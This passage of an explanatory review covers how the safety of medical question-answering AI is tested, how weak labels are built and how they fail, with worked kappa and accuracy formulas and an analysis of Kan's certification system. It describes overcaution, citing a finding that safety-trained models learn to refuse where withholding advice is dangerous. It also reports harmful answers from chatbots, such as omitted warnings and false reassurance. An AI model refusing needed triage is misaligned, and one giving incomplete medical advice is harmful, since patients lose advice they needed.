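# Clinical safety validation and weak-label evidence for medical question-answering AI

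## What does it take to show that a medical question-answering system is safe?

A medical question-answering system is a computer program that writes answers to health questions asked in ordinary language. Nearly all current systems run on a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text from very large amounts of it. Researchers usually test such a system by asking it hundreds or thousands of questions, comparing its answers with a list of correct ones, and reporting the percentage it got right. A hospital thinking of buying the system, however, wants to know whether patients will come to harm. Getting from the percentage to that conclusion takes several separate inferences, and most tests supply evidence for only one or two of them.

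Medical question-answering systems serve two groups of people. Consumer chatbots answer anyone, and users can act on the answers without anyone medically trained seeing them first. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) announces that people in the United States can also connect their medical records to the chatbot. Clinician reference tools serve doctors, nurse practitioners and other clinicians. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that one such tool, OpenEvidence, grew from 355 monthly users in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. Those clinicians often asked about fields outside their own specialty, where they are presumably least able to spot a bad answer.

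Many clinician tools use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system fetches documents, such as drug labels or research papers, and then bases its answer on them. Readers can check the answer against its source, but the system can still fetch the wrong passage or use only part of the right one.

### Accurate and still unsafe

A user might ask any of these systems whether a pregnant patient can take ibuprofen. The answer depends on the week of pregnancy. Ibuprofen is an NSAID, a type of painkiller that also includes aspirin and naproxen. The US medicines regulator, the FDA (2020), advises pregnant women to avoid NSAIDs from 20 weeks unless a health professional specifically recommends one, because the drugs can cause rare but serious kidney problems in the unborn baby and leave too little fluid around it. If a professional thinks an NSAID is necessary between 20 and 30 weeks,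 they should limit it to the lowest effective dose for the shortest possible time. After 30 weeks, doctors should avoid prescribing NSAIDs because they can also cause a blood vessel near the baby's heart to close too early. This advice does not apply to the 81 mg dose of aspirin that doctors use for certain pregnancy conditions.

An answer to this question can easily be bad even when every sentence in it is true. "Avoid ibuprofen in the last three months" matches the warning on over-the-counter packs in 2020, but it leaves a woman at 22 weeks unwarned because it omits the 20-week warning. "Ibuprofen relieves pain and fever" omits the risk. "The 20-week warning does not apply in early pregnancy" is correct, but it falsely reassures a woman at 26 weeks if the system never asked how far along she was. Even "stop all NSAIDs and see your doctor" can do harm, because a woman whose doctor has already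 put her on low-dose aspirin may stop taking it while she waits for an appointment she did not need.

Evaluators keep finding such failures. *MATRI* (2026), an evaluation of a maternal health assistant, describes an answer that gave reassurance specific to one stage of pregnancy when the question had not mentioned any stage. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) reports that the system's most common form of overconfidence was acting before gathering the necessary information, which it did with 42 patients. One of them was taking methotrexate, an immune-suppressing drug, together with an NSAID. The system correctly flagged the interaction and recommended withholding the methotrexate. Withholding it could have brought back a serious illness, and the better advice was to ask the specialist.

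Omission looks like the biggest of these problems. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, found that omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors in AI advice on specialist consultations. *IatroBench* (2026) offers a possible mechanism. If developers' safety training penalises a model heavily for dangerous statements but hardly at all for dangerous silence, the model learns to refuse. Penalising every refusal is a crude fix, because the usual penalty treats declining to tell a joke the same as declining to triage a patient. For advice to cancer specialists, *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026) counts errors in both directions. When the evidence partly supports a claim, a system fails if it escalates the case needlessly or endorses the claim without the required caveats. Ibuprofen in pregnancy is this kind of partly supported claim.

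### Where the right answers come from

A test's reference standard is the set of answers or judgements it treats as correct. For multiple-choice questions, this is an answer key. For free-text answers, it is often a rubric, a list of criteria such as "mentions the 20-week limit", which may be weighted differently. The answers can be graded against the rubric by a person or by another language model, called an automated judge.

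Experts are expensive, so many test builders do without them. For example, a short program can scan drug labels for the words "avoid in pregnancy" and record "no" as the correct answer to whether the drug can be taken in pregnancy. A weak label, or constructed label, is an answer like this one, produced by a rule, a proxy or a model without an expert judging that item. In expert adjudication, by contrast, qualified clinicians judge items independently and settle their disagreements by a stated rule, such as a majority vote.

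A fair amount of published work falls in between. Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, had physicians judge 888 chatbot answers, but only one physician judged each question, so we can't tell how often a second would have disagreed. Cornelison, Axon and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of ChatGPT-3.5...*, asked a chatbot a question very close to the ibuprofen one for 87 over-the-counter drugs and compared the replies with UpToDate, a reference work for clinicians. The model is long obsolete, but using a trusted text in place of a panel is still common.

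A reference standard also needs items for which the system should withhold an answer, which is called abstention. Without them, a system that always answers is not penalized for failing to abstain.

To see how well two sets of labels match, researchers often use Cohen's kappa. Raw agreement flatters, because two raters who label at random will still coincide some of the time. Kappa removes that part:

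$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which the raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each category. Kan (2026), in *Claim-Selective Certification for High-Risk Medical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared weak labels on 100 items with a pharmacist audit of the same items. The weak labels were 47 "full support", 46 "conditional support" and 7 "conflict"; the audit gave 49, 49 and 2.

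- Observed agreement: 73 of 100 items, so $p_o = 0.73$.
- Chance agreement: $p_e = 0.47 \times 0.49 + 0.46 \times 0.49 + 0.07 \times 0.02 = 0.457$.
- Kappa: $(0.73 - 0.457) / (1 - 0.457) = 0.503$.

The weak labels get about halfway from chance to perfect agreement, which is one reason Kan describes the paper's results only as "weak-label protocol evidence". Kappa can be low even when raters agree on most items if one category dominates, as often happens in safety work. Suppose two raters each mark 95 of 100 drugs "avoid" and 5 "allow", but no drug is marked "allow" by both. They agree on 90 drugs, but chance agreement is 0.905, so kappa is slightly below zero. Readers therefore need to see both the raw agreement and kappa.

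### A grid of tests

Tests differ in where their answers come from and where their questions come from. Some test builders write or select questions for the test. Others use clinically sampled data, meaning questions or cases that they draw by a known method from the system's intended use. Combining the origin of the answers with the origin of the questions gives four kinds of test.

Kan's collection has constructed questions and weak labels. Nearly all of its 2,223 items come from public sources such as drug labels and research papers, and the items' labels follow from how Kan built the set. MedQA, a widely used set of medical examination questions, also has constructed questions, but the examination writers set the answers.

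*MedRedFlag* (2026) provides real questions with weak labels. It draws on r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where patients post questions and verified clinicians reply. An automated pipeline picked out more than 1,100 exchanges in which the clinician redirected the question instead of answering it directly. For example, a woman who is 32 weeks pregnant and asks which NSAID is gentlest on the stomach needs that sort of reply. Physicians then evaluated the pipeline's work. People who post on Reddit differ somewhat from people who message their own doctor, so *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) might offer a better sample for a hospital tool. It pairs 146,000 patient messages from a hospital's portal with clinicians' replies.

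Wu and colleagues' NOHARM benchmark has both real cases and expert answers. Its 100 base cases are electronic consultations in which a doctor at an academic medical centre wrote to a specialist for advice. Physicians then made 1,000 variants of these cases. A panel of 29 physicians rated 4,249 possible actions, with three ratings per action and 12,747 in total.

| | Right answers from weak labels | Right answers from experts |
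|---|---|---|
| **Constructed questions** | Kan's set: 2,223 items, mostly from drug labels and papers | MedQA: examination questions with the examiners' key |
| **Clinically sampled questions** | *MedRedFlag*: 1,100+ patient questions from a forum, labelled by a pipeline | NOHARM, by Wu and colleagues: 100 real consultations and their variants, rated by physicians |

### Three things a test can measure

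Two studies in the same cell can still measure different things. The easiest measure is agreement with an answer key. Bruce (2026) reported in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* that in September 2026 an OpenEvidence model called Darwin became the first to score 100% on MedQA. Even this maximum score doesn't measure how bad a wrong answer would have been.

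The second measure is potential harm, which clinicians judge by reading the advice and estimating what would happen to a patient who followed it. On NOHARM, Wu and colleagues found potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. Draelos and colleagues rated 5% to 13% of answers unsafe, depending on the chatbot, though they tested chatbots from late 2024.

Such rates depend heavily on the definition of harm. Draelos and colleagues call an answer unsafe if any element of it could harm a patient who acted on it, and they count a missing question about the patient's history as a separate fault. The raters in *MATRI* scored correctness and safety separately, and found serious correctness problems in 2 of 59 answers and serious safety problems in none. One of those two was the answer that assumed a stage of pregnancy. The raters did not class it as a safety concern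 because the question had not called for emergency referral. Under Draelos and colleagues' definitions, it would have counted as at least problematic because it did not ask about dates.

The third measure is what happened to patients. It is available only for clinically sampled questions, because a constructed question has no patient, and even then it is scarce. The Harvard-led study of OpenEvidence covered 270 million queries and established who uses the tool and for what, but its corresponding author, Anupam Jena, told Harvard Medical School that information on how AI affects patients remains limited. In shadow deployment, a hospital runs a system on live cases but hides its output from those giving care. This provides real cases and a good basis for judging harm, but it can't measure how the advice affects patients because nobody acts on it.

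### The regulators' three-part scheme

Regulators faced a version of this problem before language models arrived. In *Software as a Medical Device (SaMD)* (2017), the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of national authorities, divided the evidence for medical software into three parts.

Valid clinical association means that the output has a well-founded link to the medical condition. For advice against ibuprofen after 20 weeks, the link rests on published studies and on case reports to the FDA, including 11 pregnancies in which amniotic fluid returned to normal after the woman stopped the drug. Analytical validation means that the software turns its inputs into accurate, reliable and precise outputs. In this example, the system would have to state the 20-week limit every time it is given the right label and a clear question. Clinical validation means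 that using the output achieves the intended purpose in the intended patients during actual care. The IMDRF ties clinical validation to a positive effect on health, and it expects all software of this kind to have both analytical and clinical validation.

A benchmark score against an answer key belongs under analytical validation. The makers of a system may want it to count towards clinical validation too, and the scheme lets them support that with existing data from a different intended use if they can justify the extrapolation. Intended use is the maker's statement of what a product is for, who uses it and on whom. The dispute over benchmark scores is therefore largely about whether anyone can justify extrapolating from, for example, examination questions to the questions pregnant women type on their phones.

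The document is not a regulation. European Commission guidance has the same three parts under slightly different names. Chen (2026) reports in *SaMD Clinical Evaluation*, a consultant's guide, that the FDA withdrew its own guidance on the scheme in January 2026.

### From "scored 95%" to "safe to deploy"

Suppose a system scores 95% on a test that includes the ibuprofen question. To conclude from that score that a clinic can safely start using the system, we have to accept all of the following.

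1. The key is right. For *Medmarks* (2026), a practising physician reviewed samples from MedQA and three other popular question sets, and found many questions that nobody could answer as written, some because an image or a unit was missing, along with some clinically misleading answers. A system that agrees perfectly with a faulty key has reproduced its faults.
2. The system used medical evidence to get its score. If nearly every pregnancy item in a test has the answer "only under conditions", a program that looks for the word "pregnant" will do well.
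3. Real questions resemble the test questions. Draelos and colleagues contrast an examination question, complete with pulse, blood pressure and eye findings, with what people type into search engines: "Why is my stomach swollen and hard?" A pregnant woman may well not mention the week.
4. The score survives rewording. When physicians changed details of the NOHARM cases that should have made no difference to the advice, Wu and colleagues saw every model's performance fall.
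5. The remaining 5% is tolerable. At 1,000 questions a day that is 50 wrong answers, and it matters a great deal whether they get a brand name wrong or approve ibuprofen at 32 weeks. Automated scoring may not pick up the difference: across eight models, Diekmann, Fensore and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Safety of Large Language Models for Patient-facing Medical Question Answering*, found only a weak correlation between standard automated quality metrics and human evaluation.
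6. The product behaves like the model in the test. Wu and colleagues typed a subset of cases into the products by hand, and wherever they could compare, the results were worse than those they got through the programming interface. The two rounds of testing took place at different dates, which may explain some of the gap.
7. People make good use of the answers. In a randomised study of 101 physicians by the same team, AI assistance improved the doctors' plans, but the doctors often left out valuable recommendations that the AI had given them.
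8. Patients do better with the system than without it. Doing nothing at all carried potential for severe harm in 37% of NOHARM cases, so even the worst model beat that. A pregnant woman's realistic alternative is a pharmacist, though, and the comparison with doing nothing leaves open which of them gives safer advice.
9. The system stays the same. While Draelos and colleagues were still collecting answers from Meta's public chatbot, Meta replaced the model behind it. Fifteen of their 222 answers came from the old version and 207 from the new one.

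## How are answer labels made without experts, and how do they go wrong?

Expert labelling takes more work as a test grows. MedCalc-Bench has about 11,000 questions that ask for a standard medical score, such as a patient's risk of bleeding, and a physician labelling them by hand would have to read a patient's notes for each question. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* that fully physician-labelled sets therefore tend to be small, while reliable comparisons need large ones.

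Privacy is another reason to label records without experts. A program can label them inside a hospital, so outsiders never need to read them. ChestX-ray14, a collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, has labels that a program extracted from radiologists' reports, which are not public (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025, *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*).

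### Rules, and votes among rules

The simplest weak labels come from keyword searches, like the one that looks for "avoid in pregnancy" in a drug label. Builders can also use metadata, meaning facts about a document such as where it came from. Kan's labels depended partly on an item's source and on the type of claim it concerned. Labels like these may have little to do with the evidence attached to the question, which is the problem that Shao (2026), in *Metadata Predictability Is Not Evidence Dependence*, tests for by shuffling the evidence. (Shao and Kan are the same researcher, whose name appears in a different order on each paper.)

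Rule-made labels can be much worse in one category than in the others. In the pharmacist audit of 100 of Kan's items, 22 of the 27 disagreements were between full and conditional support, with 11 in each direction. This looks like ordinary noise between two categories that are hard to separate, although the 11 items where the rule left out a necessary condition are more worrying than the 11 where it added an unnecessary one. The "conflict" labels were far less reliable, and the audit overturned five of the seven.

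A single rule usually covers only some of the items, so researchers began to combine many. In *Snorkel*, Ratner, Bach and colleagues (2017) presented software for what they call data programming. Users write labelling functions, which are short programs that either label an item or abstain. One example takes sentences that mention a chemical and a disease. If the word "causes" appears between them, the function outputs "true" when the chemical comes first and "false" when the disease does. Otherwise it abstains.

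Snorkel then has to combine votes that often conflict, without an answer key to show which functions are reliable. It estimates their reliability from how often they agree with each other. In the simplest version, a function with accuracy $\alpha$ gets the weight

$$w = \log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

and the total weight of the "true" votes minus that of the "false" votes gives the log-odds that the item is true. A function that is right 82% of the time has a weight of about 1.5, and one that is right 62% of the time has a weight of about 0.5. One good function therefore outvotes two poor ones, though the resulting label has only a 62% chance of being correct.

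This works only if the functions make their mistakes independently. Ratner and colleagues give an example with ten functions. Five always vote the same way and are right half the time, while the other five vote independently and are right 99% of the time. A model that assumes all ten are independent estimates that the identical functions are 100% accurate and the other five are 50% accurate. Snorkel can detect such correlations and adjust for them, but agreement among labellers is weak evidence when they might share a mistake.

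Snorkel was also a tool for making training data. Ratner and colleagues assumed that its users would still have a hand-labelled test set for final evaluation.

### PubMedQA: turning a title into a question

The structure of a document can also provide a label. Jin, Dhingra and colleagues (2019), in *PubMedQA*, used the titles and abstracts of papers in PubMed, a search engine for biomedical research. Their dataset has three parts:

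| Part | Questions | Source of the answer | Yes / no / maybe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-labelled | 1,000 | Two medical degree candidates | 55.2% / 33.8% / 11.0% |
| Unlabelled | 61,200 | None | – |
| Artificially generated | 211,300 | Grammar of the title | 92.8% / 7.2% / 0% |

The expert-labelled and unlabelled parts use papers whose titles are already questions, such as "Does ibuprofen increase perioperative blood loss during hip arthroplasty?" The system reads the abstract without its conclusion and answers yes, no or maybe. For the expert labels, only one of the two annotators could see the conclusion. They discussed their disagreements and dropped any question they couldn't settle.

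Jin and colleagues estimate that as few as 1% of these labels may be wrong. The two annotators had individual error rates of 9.6% and 22%, so if their errors are independent, both are wrong on about 2% of questions. The estimate also assumes that when both are wrong, they give the same wrong answer about half the time. But two people reading the same ambiguous abstract may well make the same mistake, so the true rate could be higher.

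For the artificial part, a program does all the work:

1. It finds papers whose title is a statement with a present-tense verb and whose abstract has a separate conclusion.
2. It turns the title into a question by moving or adding a word such as "is" or "do".
3. It records "no" if the original verb was negative and "yes" if it was not.

The program turns the title "Spontaneous electrocardiogram alterations predict ventricular fibrillation in Brugada syndrome" into the question "Do spontaneous electrocardiogram alterations predict ventricular fibrillation in Brugada syndrome?" and records the answer "yes". Another title states that liver grafts from selected older donors "do not have" significantly more of a certain injury. The program turns this into a question about whether they do, and records "no".

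No one checks that the study supports its title. Since most titles of this kind are positive, a system that always answers "yes" scores about 93% on the artificial questions. BioBERT, a language model of the time, scored 96.5%. On the expert-labelled test questions, the best version of BioBERT scored 68.1%, compared with 78.0% for a single annotator who couldn't see the conclusion. The expert questions include "maybe" answers and have a more even mix of yes and no, so the gap between BioBERT's two scores doesn't reflect label error alone, but it does show that the 96.5% is a poor guide to performance on the real task.

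Jin and colleagues used the artificial questions only for training. The public leaderboard uses 500 expert-labelled questions, according to *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2025), so a reported PubMedQA score is usually not a weak-label result. But even a correct answer is far from medical advice. When a question asked whether patients benefit from a drug, the annotators answered "yes" if the paper found a significant difference between the treated and control groups, so a correct "yes" can rest on one small study.

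### Questions with a built-in answer

A program can also write a question with a known answer by taking a sentence from a research paper, hiding the name of a drug or disease, and asking the system to fill the gap from the surrounding text. These are called cloze questions. The survey *Recent Advances in Automated Question Answering In Biomedical Domain* (2021) says that cloze questions have been used to train models but cannot be considered question-answering benchmarks.

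The recorded answer is right in that it is the word the original sentence used, but other answers may be just as good. If the sentence is "Pregnant women should avoid ibuprofen from 20 weeks" and the program hides "ibuprofen", a system that answers "naproxen" gets no credit, even though the FDA's warning covers both drugs.

Builders now often have a language model write the labels. In MedCalc-Bench, GPT-3.5 matched patients' notes to suitable questions, GPT-4 extracted the relevant facts, such as age and laboratory values, and ordinary code calculated the score. A mistake at any of these steps ends up in the answer key.

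### The warning from chest X-rays

Radiology relied on weak labels at scale before language models could write them. The program that labelled ChestX-ray14 searched radiology reports for keywords and was meant to recognise negations. The dataset's documentation gave an expected accuracy of more than 90%. In *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets*, the radiologist Oakden-Rayner (2019) checked 50 images for each label. He used both a lenient standard, which accepted anything the image could plausibly show, and one closer to normal clinical practice. The table gives the precision of some of the labels, which is the share of images with a label that really show the finding.

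| Label | Published precision | Audit, lenient | Audit, clinical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 100% | 70% | 52% |
| Atelectasis (partly collapsed lung) | 99% | 80% | 50% |
| Pneumonia | 66% | 60% | 50% |
| Pneumothorax (air around the lung) | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Emphysema | not given | 14% | 10% |

The emphysema labels were mostly wrong because the word has two meanings. In 86% of the images with that label, the patient had air trapped under the skin, also called emphysema, rather than the lung disease.

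The pneumothorax labels may be the most dangerous, even though they look good. In 80% of those images, the patient already had a chest drain, which is the treatment for pneumothorax, and often no other sign of the condition was visible. Among images without a drain, precision fell to 60%. A system trained on these labels might learn to recognise drains instead of the condition itself, and so miss patients who haven't been treated yet.

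The published figures came from a different collection and measured how well the program read reports. Even a perfect reader of reports would have produced many bad labels, because a report does not fully describe an image. In *VisualCheXbert*, Jain, Smit and colleagues (2021) compared two sets of labels for 500 X-ray studies. One radiologist worked only from the summary section of each report, while five others looked at the images and voted. The average kappa, which measures agreement between the two sets, was between 0.31 and 0.43, depending on how the researchers counted uncertain labels.

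*Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports* (2019) found that, of 1,000 imaging studies, 239 had a normal report but an abnormal image reading, and 194 had the reverse. In 101 of the studies, the image readers found an enlarged heart that was missing from the report-based labels. Radiologists in intensive care, where patients often have repeated X-rays, don't always mention an enlarged heart again unless something important has changed.

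Two other widely used collections, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, have similar problems. Rafferty and Rajan had two radiologists check 120 images from each. The radiologists agreed with 49% to 59% of the labels overall and only 15% to 45% of the pneumonia labels, depending on the radiologist and the collection. One MIMIC-CXR X-ray is labeled "pneumonia" even though its report concludes "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia."

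These figures probably overstate how bad the collections are as a whole. The sample had equal numbers of each label, so it overrepresented difficult findings, and the radiologists disagreed with each other on about a fifth of the images.

### Random and systematic error

The effect of wrong labels on a test depends on whether the system makes the same mistakes. Take a test of yes/no questions in which a share $e$ of the labels is wrong, and a system whose true accuracy is $A$. If the label errors are independent of the system's errors, the system gets credit when both it and the label are right, and also when both are wrong. Its measured accuracy is

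$$M = A(1-e) + (1-A)e$$

With $A = 0.95$ and $e = 0.10$, this is $0.855 + 0.005 = 0.86$, which is nine percentage points below the system's true accuracy.

Evaluators can tolerate random error of this kind. The formula can be rewritten as $M = e + A(1-2e)$, so a better system still has a higher expected score as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. Differences between systems shrink, in this case by a fifth. Anyone who knows $e$, for instance from an expert-checked sample, can also calculate the true accuracy, which here is $(0.86 - 0.10)/0.80 = 0.95$.

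Suppose the system has learned to reproduce the rule that made the labels, including the 10% that are wrong. It scores 1.00 on the test, but its true accuracy is 0.90. A system that answered every question correctly would score only 0.90, so the test ranks the worse system higher.

Both cases follow from a more general formula. If $o$ is the share of questions on which the label and the system are both wrong, then

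$$M = A - e + 2o$$

If the errors are independent, $o = (1-A)e$, which gives the earlier formula. For the system that copies the rule, $o = e$. On a test with 10% wrong labels, a system with a true accuracy of 0.95 could score anywhere from 0.85 to 0.95 depending on the overlap, which can't be determined from the score alone.

Copied errors matter more for safety because they can all be the same mistake. Imagine a test on 1,000 drugs, with an answer key made by the search for "avoid in pregnancy". The rule records "allowed" whenever it doesn't find the phrase, so it mislabels 100 drugs whose warnings use other words, such as "not recommended from 20 weeks". A system that copies the rule approves all 100 for pregnant women and gets a perfect score. Adding 10,000 more questions made with the same rule wouldn't reveal the errors.

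Errors like these are also hard to find. When a good system disagrees with a randomly wrong label, someone reviewing its apparent failures may notice that the label is wrong. The copying system matches the wrong labels, so it has no apparent failures to review. Oakden-Rayner warns that if the training and test labels come from the same flawed procedure, a model can learn the flaws and still do well on the test.

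When researchers test whether their results survive label error, they often simulate random errors. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), for example, sorts the wrong answers of medical language models into types. Randomly switching 37% of the labels between two of the types lowered a classifier's accuracy only from 66.3% to 60.7%. But when a second language model relabelled the answers, its labels matched 88.1% of the originals for one type and only 44.1% for the other. The paper acknowledges that its simulation may not capture this uneven disagreement.

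### How often do language models mislabel?

Some of the error in model-written labels is close to random. *BioDivergence* (2026) used a small language model to label pairs of claims from biomedical abstracts. When the same model labelled a sample again, its new labels matched the earlier ones only 70% of the time (kappa 0.456). Where the two labels differ, at least one must be wrong, and some matching labels may be wrong too.

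Larger models do not necessarily match clinicians much better. For *OmitEHR* (2026), GPT-5-mini labelled sentences from patients' notes by whether they belonged in a summary. Two clinicians then labelled 300 of the sentences without seeing the model's labels. The model agreed with one of them on 70.7% and with the other on 68.7%. The paper attributes most of the disagreement to borderline sentences, and a third reviewer often sided with the model. Still, the paper's figures imply that the two clinicians agreed with each other on 81% of the sentences, including 58 that the model labelled differently.

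*Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) found a systematic error in labels made by a language model. The model had to label whether a text gave a patient a particular diagnosis, and it sometimes gave a positive label when the text mentioned only symptoms. A human annotator reviewed every suspected case and changed the label from positive to negative for 118 of 186 patient records (63%) and 890 of 1,084 model-written texts (82%). These rates apply only to the suspected cases, but an evaluator who didn't check for this error would have kept about 1,000 false diagnoses.

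The most thorough recent audit is Ye and colleagues' study of MedCalc-Bench. Five copies of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro recalculated the answers to the 1,047 test questions without seeing the original labels, and a new label generally needed the agreement of at least four. Of the original labels, 220 were off by more than 5%, and another 66 belonged to questions that the notes gave no way to answer. That makes at least 27% of the test labels probably wrong. The errors came from all stages of the pipeline:

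- GPT-4 extracted an impossible value for one patient, possibly because it confused haemoglobin with albumin.
- The code for a coma score counted one of its components twice.
- One question asked for a correction for high blood sugar in a patient whose blood sugar was low.

Gemini's labels are also weak labels, and five copies of one model can easily make the same error, like the five identical functions in Ratner and colleagues' example. Ye and colleagues therefore had physicians answer 50 of the most disputed questions. The physicians' answers matched 37 of the new labels and 10 of the old ones. Only one physician answered each question, and because the questions were among the most disputed, neither figure measures accuracy across the whole set.

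The wrong labels made good models score too low. Four leading models from early 2026 scored between 62.5% and 69.4% with the original labels, and 16 to 23 percentage points higher with the corrected ones. Because the answers are mostly numbers, a model's wrong answer seldom matches a wrong label, so models get almost no accidental credit. Anthropic used MedCalc-Bench when it launched Claude for Healthcare in January 2026, and Ye and colleagues' attempt to reproduce the published scores suggests that those scores were based on the original labels.

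Training on the labels is more dangerous because it teaches a model to match them. Ye and colleagues trained two copies of a small model, Qwen3-8B, rewarding one for matching the original labels and the other for matching the new ones. Both started at 28% on the 50 questions that physicians had answered. The copy trained on the new labels reached 51.9%, and the other reached 38.4%.

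## What does a good result on weak labels prove?

Kan's *Claim-Selective Certification* (May 2026) tests a system on 319 drug questions with weak labels. The system made no unsupported critical claims and chose the right kind of answer 90% of the time. Kan doesn't present these results as proof of safety, and gives enough detail for readers to see why they aren't.

### How the system answers a question

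Many retrieval systems make a single choice between answering and abstaining. Kan argues that this is too coarse for medicine, because the documents fetched for one question may support a dosing limit, contain too little about monitoring, and contradict each other on whether a patient should take the drug at all. Kan's system therefore works claim by claim:

1. It takes the question and the retrieved documents, identifies the question's intent (for example, whether it is about dosage or pregnancy), and drafts the claims that an answer might make.
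2. It compares each claim with each piece of evidence and produces three scores, for support, conflict and limitation.
3. It combines the scores and, depending on the intent, marks each claim as certified, condition-limited, conflicting or omitted.
4. It writes a certificate that links every claim in the answer to its evidence.
5. It picks one of four actions. If it has no claim to make, it abstains. If the evidence materially disagrees, it reports a conflict. If the evidence directly certifies every critical claim, it gives a full answer, and otherwise a partial one.

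Suppose someone asks whether a pregnant woman can take ibuprofen. The 20-week warning limits the claim that she can, so the system should mark the claim as condition-limited and give a partial answer that includes the warning.

Step 3 uses fixed rules, with separate branches for different intents. Kan counted 141 numeric constants in that part of the code. Small changes to the general thresholds did not change the results, because the intent-specific branches determine the important decisions.

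### The headline numbers

Kan uses three main measures. The unsupported critical claim rate (UCCR) covers what the system should not have said:

$$\text{UCCR} = \frac{\text{unsupported critical claims in the answers}}{\text{all critical claims in the answers}}$$

Partial answer utility (PAU) covers what it should have said:

$$\text{PAU} = \frac{\text{usable claims that the answers keep}}{\text{all usable claims in the answer key}}$$

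Action accuracy is the share of questions on which the system's action matches the weak label. The table compares Kan's system with some of the alternatives on the test questions.

| Design | UCCR | PAU | Action accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 21.9% | 76.9% | 58.6% |
| Answers or abstains | 0% | 76.6% | 46.7% |
| Claim by claim, same thresholds for every intent | 0% | 97.3% | 55.2% |
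| Kan's rules, but a trained model scores the evidence | 0% | 99.0% | 86.5% |
| Kan's full system | 0% | 99.7% | 90.0% |

The zero is the least informative number here, because four of these five designs achieve it, including one that picks the wrong action on more than half of the questions. It also comes from only 306 critical claims, so the true rate could be as high as about 1.2%, the upper end of Kan's interval.

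UCCR uses the certificate's own definition of support, under which disclosing a conflict, for instance, can count in a claim's favor. It therefore doesn't measure how many claims are unusable according to the answer key. Kan reports separately that 97.4% of the 306 claims the system treated as usable were usable according to the key. UCCR counts none of the other 8 as unsupported. The design with the same thresholds for every intent has 15 such claims and still has a UCCR of zero.

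The PAU of 99.7% means the system kept 298 of 299 usable claims. The one it lost was a drug-label claim about pregnancy. On the 14 pregnancy questions in the test, the system chose the labelled action only 8 times. Fourteen questions are far too few to estimate a rate, but the overall 90% offers little reassurance to a buyer who cares about pregnancy.

Kan's scoring partly decides the comparison with answer-or-abstain systems in advance. It treats "answer" as "full", so these systems are automatically wrong on the 132 questions labelled "partial" or "conflict" and could not have scored above 58.6%.

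### Guessing the action without the evidence

A shortcut control is a predictor deliberately given only part of the input. If it does well, the test doesn't require the missing part. Kan's most informative control uses the question's source and intent but not the evidence. It always outputs the action that was most common for that combination in the training set.

| Predictor | Correct out of 319 | Accuracy |
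|---|---|---|
| Always "full" | 187 | 58.6% |
| Most common action for the intent | 285 | 89.3% |
| Most common action for the source and intent | 297 | 93.1% |
| Kan's full system | 287 | 90.0% |
| Full system, evidence shuffled between questions | 258 | 80.9% |
| Full system, intents shuffled between questions | 149 | 46.7% |

The lookup rule gets ten more questions right than the full system. This difference could be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the full system runs from 86.5% to 93.1%. But the full system, unlike the rule, reads the evidence, and this has produced no visible gain in accuracy. Even the rule that uses intent alone is only two questions behind.

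The reason seems to be that Kan's system rules and the weak labels both depend partly on an item's source and intent. The system and the labels can therefore agree without either being medically correct. Shuffling the intents hurts performance far more than shuffling the evidence, which fits this explanation.

Kan argues that the lookup rule produces only an action. It doesn't give a pharmacist the claim that is safe to make, the condition under which it is safe, or the document that supports it. This difference matters, because a bare "partial" would be useless to a patient. However, it only supports using certificates as a format. The evidence on their quality comes from UCCR and PAU, which rest on the same weak labels.

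### An audit with two numbers

Under the name Shao, Kan has turned these controls into a general audit. The first number is the metadata prior dominance score, or MPDS:

$$\text{MPDS} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the best guess from metadata}}{\text{accuracy of the full system}}$$

The second measures how much the evidence matters:

$$\Delta\text{Evi} = \text{accuracy with the right evidence} - \text{accuracy with shuffled evidence}$$

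The auditor shuffles the evidence by keeping each question with its label but attaching evidence from a different item. Shao averaged over eight random shuffles but recommends at least 20.

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar ratio for images, dividing models' accuracy without the images by their accuracy with them. Four leading models from late 2025, tested on six benchmarks, kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average without the images. A small text-only model trained on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark outscored every leading model tested on that benchmark and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

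A ratio like this can mislead in both directions. Shao constructed a version of HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, on which MPDS is 0.64, which suggests that the metadata don't dominate, but $\Delta$Evi is exactly zero, meaning that the evidence makes no difference. Shao built this example to show that such a mismatch is possible, and found no natural benchmark that behaves the same way.

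A system may still use the evidence it is given even when someone could guess the answers without it. Windisch, Koechli and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Use Provided Evidence or Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge?*, asked three commercial models whether each of 250 cancer trials had met its main goal. The models were right 96% to 97% of the time when given the abstract, 79% to 88% when given only the title, and 63% to 67% when given only the paper's identification number. The scores without abstracts suggest that the models remembered some of the trials. But when Windisch and colleagues edited the abstracts to reverse the result, the models followed the edited text in 95% to 99% of cases, even when the real identification number was included and could have prompted them to recall the original.

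Shao's tests on existing benchmarks show another way to go wrong. The "reader" in this table is the model that takes the test. The simple reader uses word frequencies, and the stronger ones are transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models.

| Benchmark | $\Delta$Evi, simple reader | $\Delta$Evi, stronger readers |
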